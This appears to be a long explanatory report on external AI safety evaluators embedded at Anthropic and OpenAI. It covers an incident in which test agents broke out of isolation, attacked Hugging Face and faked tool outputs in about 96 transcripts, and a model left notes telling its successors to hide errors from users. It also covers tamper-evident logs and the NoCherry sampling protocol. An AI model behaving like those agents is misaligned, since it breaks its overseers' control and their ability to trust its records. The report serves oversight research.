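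On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and tell readers about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters because employees may not criticise their employer in front of a manager. Models also change quickly, so a delayed report can be out of date when it appears. METR's November review, for example, described the models Anthropic had in July.

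METR's October proposals also covered experiments on unreleased models. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR also outlined an "alignment assessment", a broad survey of misaligned behaviour meant to establish the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause.

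Anthropic announced its own terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a day after METR's proposals. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's leaders have encouraged staff to work directly with the evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

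Anthropic does not let METR see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model's network). Without customer data, METR can study how Anthropic's own staff use the company's models but will struggle to check claims about how the models behave for customers. METR may also find it harder to judge whether a new design lets a model reason in ways that its written reasoning doesn't show, because it can't see the architecture.

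Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR said its report would describe its scope, access and other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms are much better than those of most of METR's earlier reviews, over which Anthropic held a general veto.

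Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- In the top tier, which METR occupies, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

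SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Redacting the details is justified because this material is dangerous to publish, but a right to withhold approval for publication could keep even SecureBio's overall verdict from the public. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

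### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

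| Assessor | Subject | Time | Records and other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months | Relevant code and data, training results with rewards and available reasoning, checkpoints, flagged behaviour, selected staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
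| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documents, selected staff |
| Goodfire | Faults and undesired behaviour that show up in a model's internal workings during training | Unclear | "Deep access" to models and systems |

METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was narrower than METR's October proposal. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to let METR carry out a broader assessment of its monitoring systems, though they have not settled the scope. That assessment would follow a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.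 According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities.

Transluce's first assignment covers the tests. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Transluce and OpenAI plan to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a further assessment, which would include how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. That could be more valuable, because even a good test does little good if the company ignores the result.

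Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, so its work is hard to describe as an outside review. But Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### Apollo's rules for evidence

Apollo has agreed to assess four claims about subversion, which it defines as attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims depend on each other. For example, if a model could hide its reasoning about subversion, a search that found no attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence that none occurred.

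Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This distinction may be hard to apply, since a transcript that shows serious misconduct may also reveal a valuable training method. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limitations "meta-transparency".

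The rules are stricter for anything Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in August, Apollo could ask OpenAI to formally attest to this or look for a week-long gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim, but it could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

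A reasonable case for this rule is that employees can be mistaken, and a company's formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark. However, Apollo needs records to prove anything independently, and its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If the gap fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm it.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem without the company's knowledge would therefore have to go elsewhere. This arrangement gives employees much less privacy than the private interviews that METR proposed.

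### Records, publication and money

The most important difference between the two arrangements is who decides where the evaluators look. METR's team at Anthropic has broad access with a few exclusions, so it should be able to search for records that nobody at the company has thought to mention. At OpenAI, each assessor starts with an agreed scope. METR can search freely within its one training run, but it presumably has to ask for access if it finds a clue that leads to a different run. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Technical infeasibility could justify withholding a great deal if OpenAI's logs are hard to search.

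Under the published terms, Anthropic cannot suppress an unfavourable conclusion by METR, and OpenAI cannot suppress one by Apollo, but both companies can remove supporting evidence. For OpenAI, this is still an improvement on June, when METR needed the company's approval to publish its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether METR will need approval again for its report on the training run.

METR accepts no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. It relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. One of its public funders is UK AISI, whose July incident METR may review, so METR is less financially independent of UK AISI than of Anthropic.

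Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic argued in its October post that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire for their assessments.

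It is also unclear who can end either arrangement early. OpenAI may not need the power to end its engagements with Apollo and Transluce, because they are short and it can let them expire. An evaluator that hopes for a second engagement, or for promotion to a higher tier, has a reason to avoid offending the company. Multi-year terms that the company couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce this pressure.

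### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account and Wang's warning that other staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to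 outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It later described a "significant breach of trust". On 8 October the researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluation.

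Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. OpenAI's list of approved employees might help a little, because the people on it know that they are allowed to talk. But when OpenAI announced Apollo's terms in November, all three researchers said that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden, according to thezvi.

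### Staffing, independence and Altman's pledge

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of examined practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

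The volume of records supports Krell's point. If six people each read 20 transcripts every working day, they would need about 16,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned for hacking incidents. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and it doesn't claim that the evaluators can check everything. It is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

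Critics of both companies also object that the developers choose their own evaluators. Some compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate AI companies directly. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of it. OpenAI says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence.

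OpenAI has attracted the most criticism for the gap between its terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work.

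OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The announcement links the programme to OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord and, according to thezvi, leaves out Altman's September pledge.

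"Employee-like access" is a vague standard, because many employees can't see everything either, and Anthropic also excludes some information. But it would be unusual for an employee to be allowed to speak only to approved colleagues and to lose access after six weeks. OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. The agreements may still produce good research, and even critics such as Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, regard them as reasonable collaborations.

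As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious omission in the subjects OpenAI chose. Anthropic described that kind of check as a main purpose of embedded evaluation. An assessor could find every alignment test at OpenAI excellent without learning whether managers had overruled the results.

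### What standing access adds to a sample request

Outsiders can only request samples from evaluations they know about, and some of the most important evidence may come from a training run or internal project they have never heard of. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. A random sample from tests of the finished model might contain no evidence of this.

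Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Test transcripts contain little information about either.

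Access to checkpoints also lets evaluators see how a model changes during training. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. An evaluator with only the finished model could measure this tendency but wouldn't know when it appeared or which stage of training strengthened it.

Standing access can also solve the completeness problem. An evaluator inside the company could compare the developer's list of samples with the computing job records, find any missing runs, such as the 20 crashed ones in the invented example, and ask an engineer what happened to them.

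Embedded evaluators can't read every transcript, so they still need to sample. Six people reading 20 transcripts a day could read 12,000 in 100 working days. If the transcripts were chosen at random, the evaluators would have about a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 4,000 transcripts, but only about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. To find rare events, they would have to search the records with AI models, follow up alerts and listen to staff. They can do this only if the company gives them enough time and computing power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

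The public gets none of this access. When METR reports on Anthropic, readers will see its conclusions and the unredacted evidence, but they can't check whether METR searched in the right places or misread what it found. METR has made such a mistake before, when it repeated Anthropic's incorrect account of an Anthropic employee survey. Readers who see a public dispute about a redaction will know that something important may be missing, but they can't judge whether it would have changed their minds.

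Readers have more reason to trust METR than a company reporting on its own product, especially because METR takes no money from AI companies. They would have even more reason if a second evaluator examined the same evidence. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different subjects, so they have few opportunities to check each other's work. OpenAI could change this with little effort by giving Apollo and METR the same random set of transcripts from one training run and letting them publish how often they agreed.

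## The Hugging Face incident and the problem of incomplete records

Even an evaluator who works inside a company can search only the records that exist, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's were incomplete or false. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym with agents it meant to isolate from each other and the internet. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July and added on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved.

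METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published with its technical report. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

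### Three visits and 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and how well the company responded. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

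OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which METR could check the transcripts against. On its second visit, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later matched six. When OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, it could match only 25%, and it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

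METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August. It was willing to continue without it if it could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take longer. After the test, OpenAI invited METR back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. Because METR knew the search rule, it could work out what the rule would miss. That is much harder to do when a company picks transcripts that look relevant.

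METR then drew another 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them, matched six more to an agent in its collection, and could not attribute the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but many of their transcripts had gaps or ended early. It estimated that its records included a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

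This was a good test, and other investigators could copy it wherever two systems record the same events. But 100 messages are too few to detect a small omission. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of ten of the 1,200 agents, and those ten had posted as often as the others, METR could have expected to find about one message without an author, which is what it found. A failed search could also explain this result, so it is no reason to suspect OpenAI, but the test could not have ruled out such an omission.

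The test also relied on the message board being complete. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it, but METR did not check this estimate carefully. Agents also communicated through outside services. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

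### What METR delegated and what it could not see

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one million tokens, so METR's team could not have read even one of the longer transcripts in full during its six days. It therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the messages and selected passages from the transcripts themselves, and checked Sol's work where they could. They did not have time to read much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches.

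Sol was an unreliable assistant. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR's figure of 700 attackers comes from one of Sol's searches, so it depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

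Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. One commenter on METR's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called relying on Sol unacceptable if models might really be scheming together. Others asked whether METR could have used another developer's model. That would have been a valuable check, even on a small random set of transcripts, because such a model would have had less in common with the agents.

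METR could not run experiments on the internal model that accounted for the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. METR could not search OpenAI's storage and had to request each set of data, though it spoke to nine of the company's researchers. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated when each action happened from clues in the text, such as a date that an agent had looked up, and validated its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of events in its report is therefore approximate.

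OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It admitted that, while drafting, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stood by its findings. One commenter on LessWrong argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could also refuse to invite METR next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its data proved insufficient. Both points are fair, since the report would have been much worse without the extra visits and METR had no right to them.

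### Where the two reports differ

METR and OpenAI both attribute most of the attack to the internal model, and both found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated systems. Their agreement is less reassuring than if they had used separate evidence, because both relied mainly on OpenAI's records.

METR thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, so readers can't use it to settle the question. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the report for this.

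The reports also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made it look as if a tool had returned something it had not. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had changed an entry after the system recorded it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit.

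All the false outputs METR noticed were small, obvious tests. But METR found them only on its third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. The new search also missed at least one case METR already knew about, so the true number is probably higher than 96. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, though it acknowledged that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace in the transcript.

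### Can anyone prove the records complete and unaltered?

Neither report can prove that METR received every relevant transcript, that nobody changed one before handing it over, or that every action in a transcript happened as shown. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that this was wrong. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement, because OpenAI published nothing in July that would let them detect later changes to its logs.

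METR and OpenAI do not appear to have answered this criticism directly, although METR disclosed most of the weaknesses behind it. There are still good reasons to believe the main findings. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. According to OpenAI, these included the address of an OpenAI system and an outside account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. To falsify the story, a company would also have had to make hundreds of long transcripts agree with each other and with tens of thousands of messages within a few weeks. OpenAI also presumably would not have forged transcripts that made it look bad, as these did.

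These arguments are good reasons to doubt wholesale forgery, but they do little to rule out the removal of a few transcripts. If five agents had done something much worse than the rest, a company could have deleted their records without noticeably changing the overall results.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would help, but researchers would still have reason to doubt the log if the company could edit it without detection. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes stronger isolation, more monitoring and faster shutdowns, but not a tamper-evident log, in which any later change is detectable.

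### Adler's idea of publishing hashes early

By spring 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had described how such a log might work. A company could publish a hash of each agent's transcript almost immediately after producing it. If the agent later turned out to have done something serious, the company could reveal the transcript and prove that nobody had altered it since.

A developer could make the same kind of commitment after an ordinary evaluation, but the timing is more important here. Nobody at the company would know yet which transcripts were going to matter, and by the time a journalist or regulator asked questions, it would be too late to rewrite the transcripts.

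Adler stopped short of recommending that companies do this, because he thought the hashes might reveal other information. He also doubted that a matching hash would convince people unless the company had announced the system in advance and a third party had verified that it worked as claimed. Even then, sceptics could accuse the company of planting a false transcript to use later. A company might be tempted to plant one that made it look innocent, though it would be strange to plant an incriminating one.

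### How an append-only log works

Publishing a separate hash for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned for hacking incidents would take about 15 gigabytes. A hash tree lets a company commit to all of them with a single 32-byte hash.

Suppose there are only four transcripts. The company computes a salted hash of each, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

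- A = hash of (h1, h2)
- B = hash of (h3, h4)
- Root = hash of (A, B)

The company publishes only the root. If a reviewer later asks for the third transcript, the company hands over the transcript, its salt, h4 and A. The reviewer computes h3 from the transcript and the salt, B from h3 and h4, and the root from A and B. If the result matches the published root, the third transcript was in the log when the company published the root. The two extra hashes, h4 and A, are called an inclusion proof and reveal nothing useful about the other three transcripts.

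Each time the number of transcripts doubles, the proof grows by one hash. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) transcripts, the reviewer needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The full list of hashes would take over 33 million bytes.

The company can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose it adds four more transcripts, whose hashes combine into a single hash called C. The new root is the hash of the old root and C. A reviewer who kept the old root asks for C, combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four transcripts are still there, unchanged and in order. If the company had deleted or edited the third transcript, it could not have produced a C that gave a match. For some other numbers of transcripts the proof takes a few more hashes, but it stays very short.

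A dishonest company could keep two logs and show one root to METR and another to the EU AI Office. To prevent this, either companies have to publish each root where everyone sees the same value, or several outside organisations have to keep dated copies and compare them.

With such a log, METR could have begun by asking for every entry between the roots of 7 July and 13 July. OpenAI would have had to produce a list of hashes that led from one root to the other, and it could not have dropped an entry without breaking the chain. METR could then have asked for any transcript on the list, or drawn some at random with a protocol such as NoCherry. If OpenAI had deleted a transcript, its hash would have remained on the list with no matching file, so METR would have known that a transcript was missing, though not what it contained.

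### Keeping the amount of activity secret

The main objection to publishing a hash for each transcript is that outsiders could count the hashes. Adler pointed out that the totals would reveal how much work a company was giving its agents and how quickly that amount was growing. Rivals could also infer that the agents still needed a lot of human direction if the number of transcripts fell sharply whenever employees were asleep.

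A reply to Adler suggested publishing one root at fixed intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. A root is 32 bytes long whether the log has gained a thousand entries or none, so an observer learns nothing from the stream of roots. The company would then publish 1.7 million roots a day, or about 55 megabytes, which is a manageable amount of data. The interval determines how long someone has to change a record before the company commits to it. One root a minute would probably be enough to stop employees from rewriting a transcript after an incident, but agents work much faster than people and might change a record within that minute.

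For the same reason, the company should log each action as it happens rather than wait for the agent to finish. At least one agent in the July incident was active for about two days, so a log that recorded only finished transcripts would have left its early actions unprotected for most of that time.

Even with fixed intervals, a reviewer can tell from an inclusion proof of 20 hashes that a standard log holds more than 524,288 entries. The reply to Adler proposed solving this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simpler method is to fill the log with dummy entries. But then a company could claim that an embarrassing transcript was a dummy, so it should have to label each dummy before hashing it. If a reviewer picked a dummy, the company would open it and show the label. The company could not add that label to a real transcript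 afterward, because the hash would no longer match.

Adler also worried that someone might eventually break the hash function. A break would be unlikely to expose the transcripts, because a 32-byte hash cannot hold the text of a million-token record. It would do more damage to the log's value as evidence, since a company might then be able to replace a transcript with another that had the same hash. The company could guard against this by committing to the old log again with a newer hash function before the old one failed.

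### What such a log cannot show

An append-only log protects only the records that reach it. METR estimated that, after the agents found the message board, 3% to 4% of their activity was missing from the records because their computing environments had restarted. If OpenAI had logged each action immediately, somewhere the restarts did not affect, it would have kept much of that activity. A log of finished transcripts would have had the same gaps. No log can reveal an agent that someone ran outside the logging system, so a reviewer would still have to compare the log with computing records.

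The 96 transcripts with false outputs are a harder problem. Even if OpenAI had hashed them as it produced them, each would have passed every check, because the false output was in the record from the beginning. The company therefore has to create the record somewhere the agent can't reach. The software that carries out the agent's commands could run on a separate system and sign each entry with a key the agent can't obtain, or the company could record the transcript inside a secure enclave. A second record the agent doesn't control, such as a log of network traffic, would let a reviewer check whether the events in the transcript happened.

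## NoCherry: a protocol for choosing audit samples at random

After a developer has locked its records, someone must choose which ones a reviewer reads. If the developer chooses, it can keep drawing samples until it gets a clean set. If METR chooses, METR can be confident in the draw, but readers have to trust that it did not agree on the random numbers with the developer beforehand. In November 2026, Karamuk and colleagues at Forest AI published NoCherry, a protocol that uses a public random value to select the records.

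NoCherry was built for private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret so that models can't learn them in training. The owners want to show that the questions are good without publishing them all. A developer with 1,000 unpublished transcripts is in much the same position.

### From salted hashes to a verified sample

The protocol has six steps:

1. The data holder computes a salted hash of every item. An item can be a file or a folder.
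2. The holder lists the hashes, adds the number of items, the share it will reveal and the current round of a public source of random values, and signs the list. This is the commitment.
3. The holder sends the commitment to several servers with independent operators. Each server records when it arrived. The servers receive only hashes, so they can't read the items.
4. The public source issues a new value every three seconds. The value that decides the sample comes two rounds after the round named in the commitment.
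5. Each server uses this value and the hash of the commitment to calculate which items the holder must reveal. It returns a signed receipt with the arrival time and the selection.
6. The holder opens the selected items. Anyone with the receipts and the items can check the signatures and times, repeat the calculation and match each item to its hash. This works offline, even after the servers have shut down.

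The calculation in step 5 is like shuffling a deck of numbered cards into an order set by the random value, then taking the first 100. The random value fully determines the result, so every server and every later reader should get the same sample.

The random values come from drand, a service of the League of Entropy, a collaborative project. For each value, a minimum number of League members must combine their parts of a digital signature, and the hash of that signature is the random value. A smaller group can neither predict the value nor change it. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members can't produce several and pick the one they like. Karamuk and colleagues rule out Ethereum, a large blockchain, as a source because some participants can bias its random values.

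### Why the commitment must come before the random value

As with any commitment, the holder has to fix its list before anyone knows the selection, or it could replace a bad transcript with a clean one. With NoCherry, it could also hide a bad transcript without forging anything, because the selection depends partly on the hash of the commitment. The holder could put new salts on the same transcripts to get a different selection, and repeat this until the sample contained no cheating run.

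Each server therefore accepts a commitment only if it arrives more than a second before the deciding value is due. This margin allows for small errors in the server's clock. A server that receives a commitment too late may not use the next round instead, because the holder might then end up with two samples to choose from. As a result, the holder has only two to five seconds after signing to reach every server.

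The reviewer has to trust the servers to record the correct arrival time of each commitment. A dishonest server could accept a commitment after the value came out and sign an earlier time, and the receipt would not reveal this. The reviewer can guard against this by choosing in advance a set of servers that must all provide receipts. The holder would then have to corrupt every one of them to backdate a commitment.

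### One draw or the best of five

If k of n items are bad and the public value selects m of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m).

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and C(n−k, m) is the number of ways that avoid all k bad items. With 1,000 transcripts, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, the fraction C(n−k, m)/C(n, m) is 900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 0.35. The sample therefore has about a 35% chance of missing every bad transcript and a 65% chance of including at least one.

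A dishonest holder can improve these odds by preparing five commitments to the same transcripts, each with different salts, and registering all five before the value comes out. It then has five different samples and shows only the best. It fails only if all five contain a bad transcript, a probability of 0.653⁵, or about 12%, so its chance of escape rises from 35% to 88%.

| Bad items among 1,000 | Escape in one draw of 100 | Escape with the best of five draws | Average number of draws until one is clean |
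|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.999% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 98.8% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 88% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.2% | About 220 |

A laptop could prepare 220 commitments in seconds, so without some limit on repeated draws, even a holder with 50 bad transcripts would soon find a clean sample.

Repeated draws also make penalties a much weaker deterrent. Karamuk and colleagues consider a holder that has one bad item and weighs only expected gains and losses. If a single draw has a 10% chance of catching the item, a penalty of nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable. With five secret draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

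NoCherry limits repeated draws by giving each audit a unique name made up of the holder's public key, a label for the series and a number. The reviewer and the holder agree on the name in advance. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and the reviewer requires receipts for the same commitment from every server on its list. One honest server can therefore block a second draw even if all the others help the holder.

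The holder might still try to abandon a bad draw. It can calculate the selection as soon as the value comes out, perhaps before the reviewer knows that the holder has registered anything. It could then claim that a server had failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the reviewer asks every required server what it registered under the old name. If any server has a commitment signed by the holder, the holder must complete that audit or fail it. The reviewer accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has such a commitment.

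This is harsh on an honest holder, which fails if one server breaks down while the others accept its commitment. But it seems justified, because the reviewer can't tell a real breakdown from a made-up one. The designers could reduce the problem by using a later random value, which would give the holder more time to reach every server and add only a minute to an evaluation that has already taken days.

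The online documentation of NoCherry describes an earlier version without these safeguards. That version made disclosure optional and encouraged people with a single item to commit it again whenever it wasn't drawn. At 10% per draw, an item committed ten times has about a 65% chance of being selected at least once. Repeating the commitment works well if reviewers see every attempt, but a dishonest holder could publish only the receipts from draws that missed the item.

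### Tests and costs

Karamuk and colleagues tested the rule that fixes the random round. They ran three servers on a local test system and used live values from drand. In 630 trials, servers that accepted the same commitment always agreed on the round. The servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions. The researchers deliberately caused many of the rejections by holding submissions back for one to six seconds in 420 of the trials. Without the rule, the servers chose different rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and the samples also differed in 208 of those.

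Getting all three servers to accept was harder. When the holder's software took the current round from a public relay, the relay's information was often out of date, and only 39 of 70 trials without a deliberate delay succeeded at all three servers. When the software also checked its own clock, 126 of 140 trials succeeded. All 14 failures occurred when the researchers had spread the arrivals over at least 2.5 seconds.

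NoCherry needs little computing time or storage. On a laptop, committing 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds and checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds. Hashing the files themselves takes longer, about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes. A commitment needs 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items. For the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned, it would need about 32 gigabytes. The researchers mention, as future work, a version based on a hash tree, the structure behind an append-only log.

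These results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that it would work reliably between organisations on different continents. The researchers did not measure long-distance delays or drifting clocks, and the current version has not been used in production. They plan to use it first in a video benchmark that several institutions share.

### An illustration with evaluation transcripts

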